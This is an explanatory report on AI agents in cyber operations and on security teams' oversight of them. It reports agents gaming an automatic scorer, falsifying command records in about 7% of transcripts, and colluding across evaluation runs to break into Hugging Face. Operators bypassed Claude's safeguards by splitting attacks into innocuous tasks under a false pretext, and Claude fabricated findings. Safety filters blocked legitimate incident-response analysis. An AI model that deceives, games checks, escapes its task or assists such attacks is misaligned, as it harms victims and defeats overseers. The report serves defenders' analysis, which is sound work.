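# Autonomous agents in cyberattack and defence: trust and oversight for human security teams

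## What does a security team do, and what is it to trust an agent with the work?

In computer security, an autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Most agents now run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Attackers use them to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's networks. Defenders use them to sort warnings, investigate intrusions and sometimes shut an intruder out. A person on the defending side is still responsible for the network and has to find out whether the agent's work is sound, often during an intrusion.

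Security staff usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of intrusion and responds to them. Outsiders seldom see inside one, because organisations rarely share details of attacks on themselves. For their paper *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues had access to the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois. Nine people there watched over thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users. The centre keeps part of its network open to researchers anywhere in the world, so its figures will not apply to a bank or a ministry. The sequence of the work is more general, and one case from the centre's files shows it.

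### One alert, from detection to recovery

In November 2021 an attacker took over one of the centre's servers through a misconfigured Postgres database. The attacker had tried other machines the day before and failed, but got into this one at 03:42 and two minutes later downloaded three files, at least one of them malicious. The server then scanned at least 250 machines outside the centre and tried 1,069 times to log in to web services.

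Software has long detected attacks by comparing traffic and logs with a set of rules and raising an alert when something matches. In this case it raised about 1,100 alerts, all but one of them about what the captured server did to other machines. They showed almost nothing of the break-in itself. An agent could group these alerts into one incident, and a person would then check that it had not included an unrelated attack. Attacks that the alerts miss are much harder to check for. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that occurred during the four years their alert data covered.

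Next the analyst gathers evidence about which account the intruder used, what the downloaded files were, and which other machines the server had contacted. Much of this means searching a system that collects logs from many sources. An agent could run the searches and write up the result. A person then checks the write-up against some of the raw log entries and asks what the agent didn't search for. Using a language model as the investigator adds a hazard, because some of the evidence is text that the attacker wrote, in file names, emails or web requests. The attacker can use it for prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

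Alert triage means deciding which automated warnings show a real attack and which ones the team can close. Analysts can mistakenly judge a harmless event malicious (a false positive) or a malicious event harmless (a false negative). Many alerts fit neither description. Analysts speak of a "benign trigger" when a rule has matched correctly but the organisation has a good reason for what it matched, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. An agent could propose a verdict and give its reasons, which a person would check against knowledge of the organisation. Much of that knowledge, such as why the old Java is there and who asked for it, may not be in any log.

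Containment limits an intrusion, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. The NCSA's analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, suspended related servers and closed off access to Postgres. An agent with the right permissions could do all of that in moments. Before it acts, a person would want to know who depends on the machine and whether the action is within the agent's scope, meaning the systems and actions its owner has authorised. Afterwards, the person would check that the block worked and that the team can undo it.

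Recovery is slow. The timeline of the Postgres case ends on 23 December, more than six weeks after the break-in, when the server had been shut down and a restored image of it was ready for forensic study. Across the centre's attacks, investigations took 53 days on average and were mostly manual, and 65% of attacks needed more than one analyst. An agent could help reconstruct the intruder's path and draft the report. But before the machine goes back into service, a person has to be satisfied that the original fault is gone and that the intruder left no other way in.

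### Scripts, assistants and agents

Some of this work was automated well before language models. From 2020 the NCSA used a router that blocked the addresses behind certain alerts in real time, with no analyst involved. The router followed a fixed script, in which somebody chose the condition and the action in advance and the software applied them. Many SOCs have larger collections of such scripts, called playbooks. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes how playbooks handle routine events such as phishing, but argues that rigid rules often fail against an attack pattern nobody foresaw.

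An assistant reads the alert and suggests a verdict or a next search, and the analyst does the rest. An acting agent chooses each step based on what the last one returned, and carries it out. The same language model can do either job, depending on the permissions the team gives it. The person in charge can read a script's rule beforehand and see roughly where it will fail. An analyst can catch an assistant's mistake before it does harm, but an acting agent's mistake takes effect at once unless someone or something stops it.

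Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complains in *Cybersecurity AI* that vendors sell automated products as autonomous ones. By his definition, an automated system carries out predefined tasks, while an autonomous system must adapt to situations that its designers did not program. His main example is XBOW, a tool that tests other companies' systems by attacking them. It reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations reward people who report security flaws. The company behind XBOW described it as needing "no human input", but its staff reviewed the roughly 1,060 findings before submitting any. On a scale from 0 (no tools) to 5 (every task, under all conditions, with nobody involved), Mayoral-Vilches placed the most advanced tools of mid-2025 at 3 or 4.

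The XBOW example is weaker evidence than he suggests. XBOW says its staff reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and a review done for that reason does not show that the tool would have failed without it. He also works for Alias Robotics, whose tool he places at level 4. His standard for level 5 is strict because it excludes any system that a person can veto at any point, so a SOC that can stop its agent does not have an autonomous one, even if it rarely does so. His ratings of particular products will have aged since 2025. His practical advice, to ask what people were doing behind the scenes when a product earned its reputation, holds up better.

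A single number for a whole product's autonomy leaves out too much. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. An agent that searches the logs by itself, proposes a verdict and cannot act on any machine would rate high on acquiring and analysing, somewhere in the middle on deciding, and at zero on doing. The model is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far, and it assumes that automation changes people's work and does not simply remove it. For example, an analyst who used to search logs now checks the agent's search, which takes a different skill.

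Mohsin and colleagues apply the idea to the SOC with five levels of autonomy, each tied to a role for the analyst and a degree of trust that suits the task. They tested it in a simulated network, so how well it would work in a real SOC is an open question. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's criticism that this whole family of models, which is based on theories of how people process information, may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. The four functions are still useful for stating exactly what a team has handed over, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well the team will then perform.

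A person in the loop approves each of an agent's actions, a person on the loop watches and can stop the agent, and a person out of the loop takes no part while it acts. The person's position depends on the task, not the product. A SOC might be out of the loop when its tools block a known scanning address, but in the loop, through an approval rule, before they can disable the finance director's account. The term "on the loop" is easy to misapply because it assumes that the watcher can understand what is happening and intervene before the harm is done. An analyst who reads the agent's log an hour later is out of the loop, even if the role is labelled "on the loop" in the procedure manual.

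### Trust, and how much of it

Trust in an agent is different from reliance on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on an agent's output or leaving a task to it. The two often go together, but an analyst with a full queue may accept verdicts from an agent she distrusts, and another may trust the agent but do a job by hand because using the agent takes longer. Counting how often analysts accept an agent's advice therefore measures their reliance on it but doesn't show whether they trust it.

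Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is at the task in hand. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse, and too little leads to disuse, where people reject useful help. They also describe two other problems that are relevant to a SOC. Trust can be too coarse, so that a large drop in the agent's reliability barely changes the analyst's opinion of it. It can also be too general. For example, an analyst who trusts "the agent" as a whole overlooks that it may be very good with phishing emails but poor with stolen cloud accounts.

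Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A habit behind such cases is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to the system even when contrary evidence is available. In security, Mayoral-Vilches warns that an organisation may buy a tool because it is called "autonomous" and then cut back its human review, though he reports no actual incident. A buyer who took XBOW's "no human input" at face value would have dropped a check that the maker's own staff performed.

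The data breach at Target, the American retailer, is a possible example of under-trust. Yang and colleagues recall that security tools raised alerts before the attack and that the SOC did not heed them. The analysts may have disbelieved the alerts or never properly looked at them. The difference doesn't matter to the attacker, but only disbelief would count as under-trust in the strict sense.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as a general goal. Judging whether trust matches reliability requires knowing which of the agent's outputs were right, and the options and aims must stay fixed while the person decides. They accept that this works for well-defined problems, but a SOC also faces problems that are not well defined. Whether a download was malicious has an answer, even if it takes weeks to arrive. Whether to cut off a server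 that forty research groups are using, on a two-in-three suspicion, depends on what the organisation values and on alternatives that nobody has listed yet, and an agent's track record at spotting malware is little help in answering it. Calibrated trust is therefore a sensible target for triage but covers only part of the decision in containment.

### Why most alarms are false

Security teams would distrust alarms even from excellent tools, for an arithmetical reason. Suppose 1% of 1,000 events on a network are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

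| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| No alert | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

About 59 alerts reach the analysts, and 9 of them, or 15%, are real. The detector is decent, but harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the harmless events is more than 90% of the malicious ones. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare malicious events are. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless events, as in a lecture example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, about 92% of alarms are false.

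Conditions on real networks are worse than those in the table. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so only one record in 50,000 relates to an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every attack could wrongly flag at most about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected so many false alarms to "teach" a security officer to ignore every alarm. He had no computer security experiments to draw on, so he reasoned from studies of power stations and mills. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes later computer security experiments in which people caught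 fewer threats when real threats had been rarer.

The NCSA's logs show a problem of the scale he describes. The centre's network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about one in 10,000 related to a successful attack. In most of the others, the detector's rules had matched correctly. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were real attacks that failed. A more accurate detector would still have raised these alerts. Filtering them out would have required knowing which matches the centre could tolerate.

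These proportions also make an agent hard to judge by its accuracy. In the table's example, an agent that closed every alert as harmless would be right about 85% of the time and would dismiss every attack the detector had caught. Its mistakes would be among the closed alerts, which an analyst with a long queue has the least reason to check. Lee and Seppelt argue in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that people's role becomes more important as automation grows more powerful. In a SOC, that role now begins after the agent has picked the evidence, left some of it out and written the account the analyst reads. This raises the question of what is left for a person to judge, and on what evidence.

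## How much of an attack do agents carry out, and where do attackers still need people?

The first large case on record of attackers using AI agents is a spying campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

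### The GTG-1002 campaign

The operators built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system split each attack into small jobs, each of which looked like routine security work on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second.

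People chose the targets. After that, they mainly gave the model approval to move from exploring a network to breaking in, to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and to take and keep particular data. Their involvement was brief in the two sequences for which Anthropic gives timings. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the model worked through a database for two to six hours, while the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes.

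The 80 to 90% figure is a rough estimate that Anthropic inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate leaves out anything the operators did by hand or with other tools, and their real share of the work may have been larger. Other security teams cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic's report names no victims and lists none of the addresses or files the intruders used. Anthropic also sells the model, and its report recommends AI to defenders.

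Outsiders disagree about how autonomous attacks have become. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US military academy's Army Cyber Institute, calls GTG-1002's campaign "the first documented autonomous cyber attack", although people approved each escalation. A year after the campaign, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking (iTnews, *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). Much of the disagreement is about whether a few minutes of human approval count as control. In this campaign they did, because the attackers used those minutes to decide whom to break into and what to take.

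The GTG-1002 operators also could not fully trust Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic says the operators had to validate every claimed result, and regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of that checking is easy, such as trying a stolen password, but judging whether a stolen document is really secret takes someone who knows the subject.

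### Operators and agents in autumn 2026

By the following autumn, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX, a free tool that appeared in July 2026, connects a language model of the user's choice to existing hacking software. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a group the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. It also told a reporter that they had compromised about 140. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* reports that this count includes intrusions in which the company has only moderate confidence.

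An operator kept sending the agents instructions in Chinese. In one intrusion, the operator supplied old stolen files containing keys that the victim had probably never changed. In another, the operator told the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. The agents let the operator run far more commands than a person could by hand, which Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, put at more than 1,500 an hour with ARTEX, compared with up to 40 by hand.

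Kaspersky, another security company, found a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which mapped the network in about five hours. Three to four days after installing it, the attackers controlled the main administrator accounts. In both campaigns, a person picked the targets and set the goals.

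At least one intrusion has happened without a human operator. Nobody typed commands during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* traces it to an AI company's internal test rather than a criminal group.

### Agents alone on a simulated network

Real campaigns show what attackers chose to delegate to agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how far an agent gets by itself. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The agent has to complete 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would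 need 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems that no model had completed before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says Anthropic gave this newer, stronger version to outside partners, so the May figures are the better guide to what those partners had.

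| AISI's result | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
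| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Neither of the ranges used in the spring had active defenders. The agents began with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The results show that an agent can cross a small, weakly protected network when nobody is watching. They leave open whether a SOC would have noticed the agent, and how it would have responded if somebody had started disabling accounts.

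AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", is much harder. It has automated protection on its machines, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The GPT-6 models worked out their own, forming hypotheses and building tools as they went, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run.)

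Several conditions favoured the agents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and switched off, for technical reasons, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. An error in the range's set-up let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Most importantly, Zero Energy had no SOC, and neither people nor software responded to the intrusion. A security team would have had many hours to notice a median run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, because many are less secure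 than the simulation.

A model's score is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do with it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models against a defended network, giving each one an attacking machine but no supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos got all the way through, scoring 80. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, yet it rivalled Mythos once the firm paired it with a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen sells a product against autonomous attacks, so it gains from alarming results, but the finding fits Vapor Panda's campaign in the autumn, which didn't need the best model available. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX, which is a harness, mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier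 cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

### What agents were said to lack

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that agents are not ready for sophisticated attacks because they lack persistence, cannot tell which targets matter and perform inconsistently. Some of the evidence in their 2026 paper is already out of date.

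The paper's main evidence on persistence is that GPT-5.2 Codex scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks. It also cites agents that stopped after reaching one objective. Newer models score higher on the benchmark. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI, gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The complete runs on AISI's ranges also show that newer models can keep going for much longer.

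On target selection, one cited study found that agents lost time on minor faults while a critical one was nearby. Zero Energy weakens this evidence because the agents there had to work out for themselves what was worth investigating, although AISI had told them exactly which account to target. These tests don't show whether an agent can decide which organisation is worth attacking or which of its secrets are worth stealing. In the real campaigns, people made those decisions.

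The criticism about consistency has held up better. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios, but its average success rate was only 59%. Its perfect record on Zero Energy comes from a single network. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that monitoring often denies a real attacker a second try at some stages, which does not happen in AISI's ranges. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored about the same on evasion (52% against 51%). Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Dotterrer and colleagues add that no benchmark measures an attacker's judgement about the risk of being identified or about when to reveal a valuable tool, and the newer results do not change that.

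### Why an unreliable agent is often good enough

Attackers can tolerate frequent failure because a failed attempt often wastes little more than computing time. If an agent succeeded in only 5% of attempts and each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the attacker would pay an average of $3,360 per success, which is cheap for access to a company's research. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Attempts against the same network are not independent, since whatever stopped the first may stop the rest, but an attacker can spread attempts over many organisations. GTG-1002, for example, failed against most of its targets but still obtained intelligence.

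One run by Storm-0940, another Chinese-linked group using ARTEX, shows how much failure an attacker may accept. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, as many as 2,900 a minute. The group still went from choosing its target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Some attackers also avoid paying for the computing. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found a campaign that used stolen keys to AI services to search for more keys.

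This reasoning fails when the attacker has to stay hidden. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, even an agent that made no technical mistakes would finish only about 19% of the time. Each retry would add another chance of detection, and a defender who has caught one attempt can close the route before the next. A spy who wants to remain in a ministry's network for years has far more to lose from a clumsy action than a criminal trying thousands of companies. So does an attacker with a single way in, or a state that does not want the attack traced back to it. These attackers have good reason to keep a person in charge, or to do the delicate part by hand.

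Current tools are poor at hiding. ARTEX doesn't try to hide by default, and its rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages of an attack stand out in logs. The NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but expects this may change once somebody designs one to be stealthy. Meyers, whose company sells monitoring, told Korean reporters that organisations can still detect these attacks if they watch their systems around the clock (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*).

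An agent's noisy activity helps defenders only if someone notices it in time. At the research computing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, failed attacks already made up at least 27% of alerts, so another burst of failed sign-ins might not have looked urgent. In its alert of 13 November 2026, the FBI said that ARTEX may trigger security alerts but that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In the fastest case Microsoft described, an agent went in five minutes from searching public code for passwords and keys to taking data from the victim's cloud secrets store.

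## What happened when agents were on both sides of one intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The company used language models too, first to sort security warnings and later to reconstruct what the intruders had done. Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and a long technical timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The two sets of agents never fought each other directly. In the notice, the company describes its models sorting warnings and analysing logs, and does not credit them with any of the containment.

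### The warning and the response

The intruders got in through the pipeline that processes datasets uploaded by users. They then collected credentials and spread over a weekend to several internal clusters (groups of servers that work as one system). The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the break-in to Saturday 11 July.

Hugging Face runs a language model over the records from its security tools to separate real signs of trouble from the daily noise. The company says it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several signals that pointed the same way. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a summary of the technical timeline, Hatagale explains that the system had joined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call, which delayed the team's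 response.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead attributes the failure to correlation, saying the evidence was never pieced together while the attack was running. Hatagale's version fits the company's own notice better, but both summaries agree that the alert's priority stayed too low. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the software acquired and analysed the information but failed at deciding what response it required. An accuracy score for the triage model would not have revealed this fault, because the model can correctly identify an attack and still fail to page anyone. The fix is not as simple as paging someone for every suspicious pattern, since most alarms are false.

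Neither the notice nor these summaries give the time of the first signal or of the first human action, so the delay between them is unknown. The break-in happened on the Saturday, and the intruders' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. People therefore stepped in within about two and a half days of the break-in.

Isolating one machine would not have stopped the intruders. Their foothold spanned eleven servers and restarted itself when somebody deleted part of it. They also passed instructions through many ordinary public web services, so they could switch to another when one stopped working. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, closed the two flaws in its dataset processing and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

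### The investigation, and the models that refused it

Hugging Face had an unusually good source in the intruders' own logs, which it recovered from another organisation's code-testing server that the intruders had used as a base. The company then used its own agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

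Doing this by hand was impractical, according to the timeline in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The steps that worked were hidden among thousands that had failed. Hatagale counted only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total.

Hugging Face estimates that the agents did in hours the log analysis that would usually take days, but the estimate is not based on a measured comparison. Three days after the intrusion ended, the company was still assessing whether customers' data had been affected, and the full timeline took another eleven days. This is still quick compared with the NCSA's average of 53 days, though the two organisations had very different attacks and resources.

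The team first sent the logs to leading commercial models through the providers' online services. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hatagale and noze both identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

The team moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can block a request. Running GLM-5.2 this way also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Blocked requests were not an obstacle for the attacking models, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do.

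Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model of this kind before they need one. The advice is sound, but most defenders would find it harder to follow than Hugging Face does. Its business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the staff to set one up during the incident. It also benefits when other companies adopt these models. It does not say how much time it lost to the refusals, which are one example of defenders' wider dependence on model suppliers.

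### How the team checked its agents' work

According to noze, the first scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the intruders had scrambled much of their data. GLM-5.2 then worked out the scrambling method and found the key in the intruders' own logs. The second scan recovered about four times as many secrets as the first. A team that had stopped after the first scan would have failed to replace about three-quarters of those credentials, without knowing it had missed any.

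In reconstructing the intrusion, the investigators compared the recovered actions with records from Hugging Face's platform, according to a passage of theirs quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying of an internal database. To see whether anyone had altered the software the company publishes, they compared each package with its digest, a short code that changes if the contents change. These checks are valuable because they do not depend on a language model's reading of the logs.

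The notice and both summaries omit how much of the agents' output people reviewed and how often it was wrong. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, also investigated the incident, spending six days at OpenAI examining the attacking agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

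They also found false evidence in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. The falsified passages were all small and appeared in OpenAI's records, not Hugging Face's. Still, any investigation that starts from an attacker's own logs runs the same risk. The obvious protection is to compare those logs with records the attacker did not write.

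OpenAI had evidence from the attacking side, so its report gives a second account to compare with Hugging Face's findings. According to noze's summary of the damage, Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets and found no unauthorised changes in its code repositories. OpenAI adds that its agents downloaded four private code repositories and changed one private repository, on a branch that was deleted before anything reached Hugging Face's products. The difference may come from the summary, or Hugging Face may have counted only changes that were still there. Either way, a victim can't easily compile a full list of the damage from its own evidence.

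A third source of evidence was a threat intelligence company, whose monitoring had automatically catalogued 544 files that the intruders left in two public repositories over about eight and a half hours. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the company points out that Hugging Face and OpenAI both based their accounts on logs of the intrusion. The files it catalogued cover a small part of the attack, so they can confirm details but not the whole sequence.

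### Finding out who was attacking

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered it. It thought somebody might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight one. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at the time. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

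Hugging Face's own evidence therefore contained a clue to the source, but a server's name in a log is weak proof of who is responsible. These intruders had worked through other organisations' machines, so OpenAI could just as well have been another victim. It took records from both companies to settle the question, a week after the intrusion had ended. If Hugging Face had known the source during the weekend, it could have asked OpenAI to stop the attack there.

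OpenAI's security staff had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In effect, they treated the alert as a benign trigger. They had identified the source correctly, but the agents were already misusing OpenAI's systems.

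The evaluation used ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Hugging Face's first notice had described a single autonomous system. It is hard to tell from a defender's logs whether one agent or several hundred chose the recorded actions.

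The two sides also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make it accept a fake solution. This second account is better supported, since the researchers could read the agents' reasoning as well as their commands. However, OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, and the researchers did not verify OpenAI's separate account.

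Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). A spy exploring a network before stealing from it would also avoid breaking things, so the security team had no good reason at the time to respond more gently.

The defenders may not have ended the attack entirely by themselves either. Many of OpenAI's agents stopped early on 12 July when their runs ended, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The number of actions that Hugging Face later recovered fell by about half between that Saturday and Sunday, and some of that drop was probably due to OpenAI's scheduling.

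### How much can happen during a wait for approval?

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion covers just under 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The attacker averaged 163 actions an hour over that period. At that average rate, an attacker could take about 41 actions while a SOC's agent waited 15 minutes for a person to approve cutting off a server.

Hatagale gives the time inside Hugging Face's own systems as about two and a half days, or 60 hours. Spreading 17,000 actions over those 60 hours would give 283 an hour and 71 during the wait. But that mixes two periods, because the total includes thousands of actions that the intruders took before they got in. The daily counts that noze reports are more useful, and they vary widely:

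| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Average in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 | 44 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 12 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 80 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 41 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | 20 |
| Whole window | 17,613 | 163 | 41 |

Even the busiest day's average doesn't show how quickly the intruders acted in bursts. According to Hatagale, once they had one badly configured credential, they gained full administrative control of two clusters within a second, which is too little time for any approval rule to involve a person. The counts are also minimums, because they include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

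The pace is less extraordinary over longer periods. If an "action" here is roughly a command, and a person can run up to 40 an hour by hand, as Meyers says, then about four people could match the average pace for the whole window, and about eight could match Saturday's. But they would have had to work for days without a break and share every discovery immediately.

The defenders also had more time than one might infer from the action counts. OpenAI reports that its agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters. If a person had received a clear warning near the start, a 15-minute wait for approval would have used only about 2% of that time. But even a much shorter wait would have been too long if the warning had come only when the intruders already held the powerful credential.

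### What Hugging Face changed

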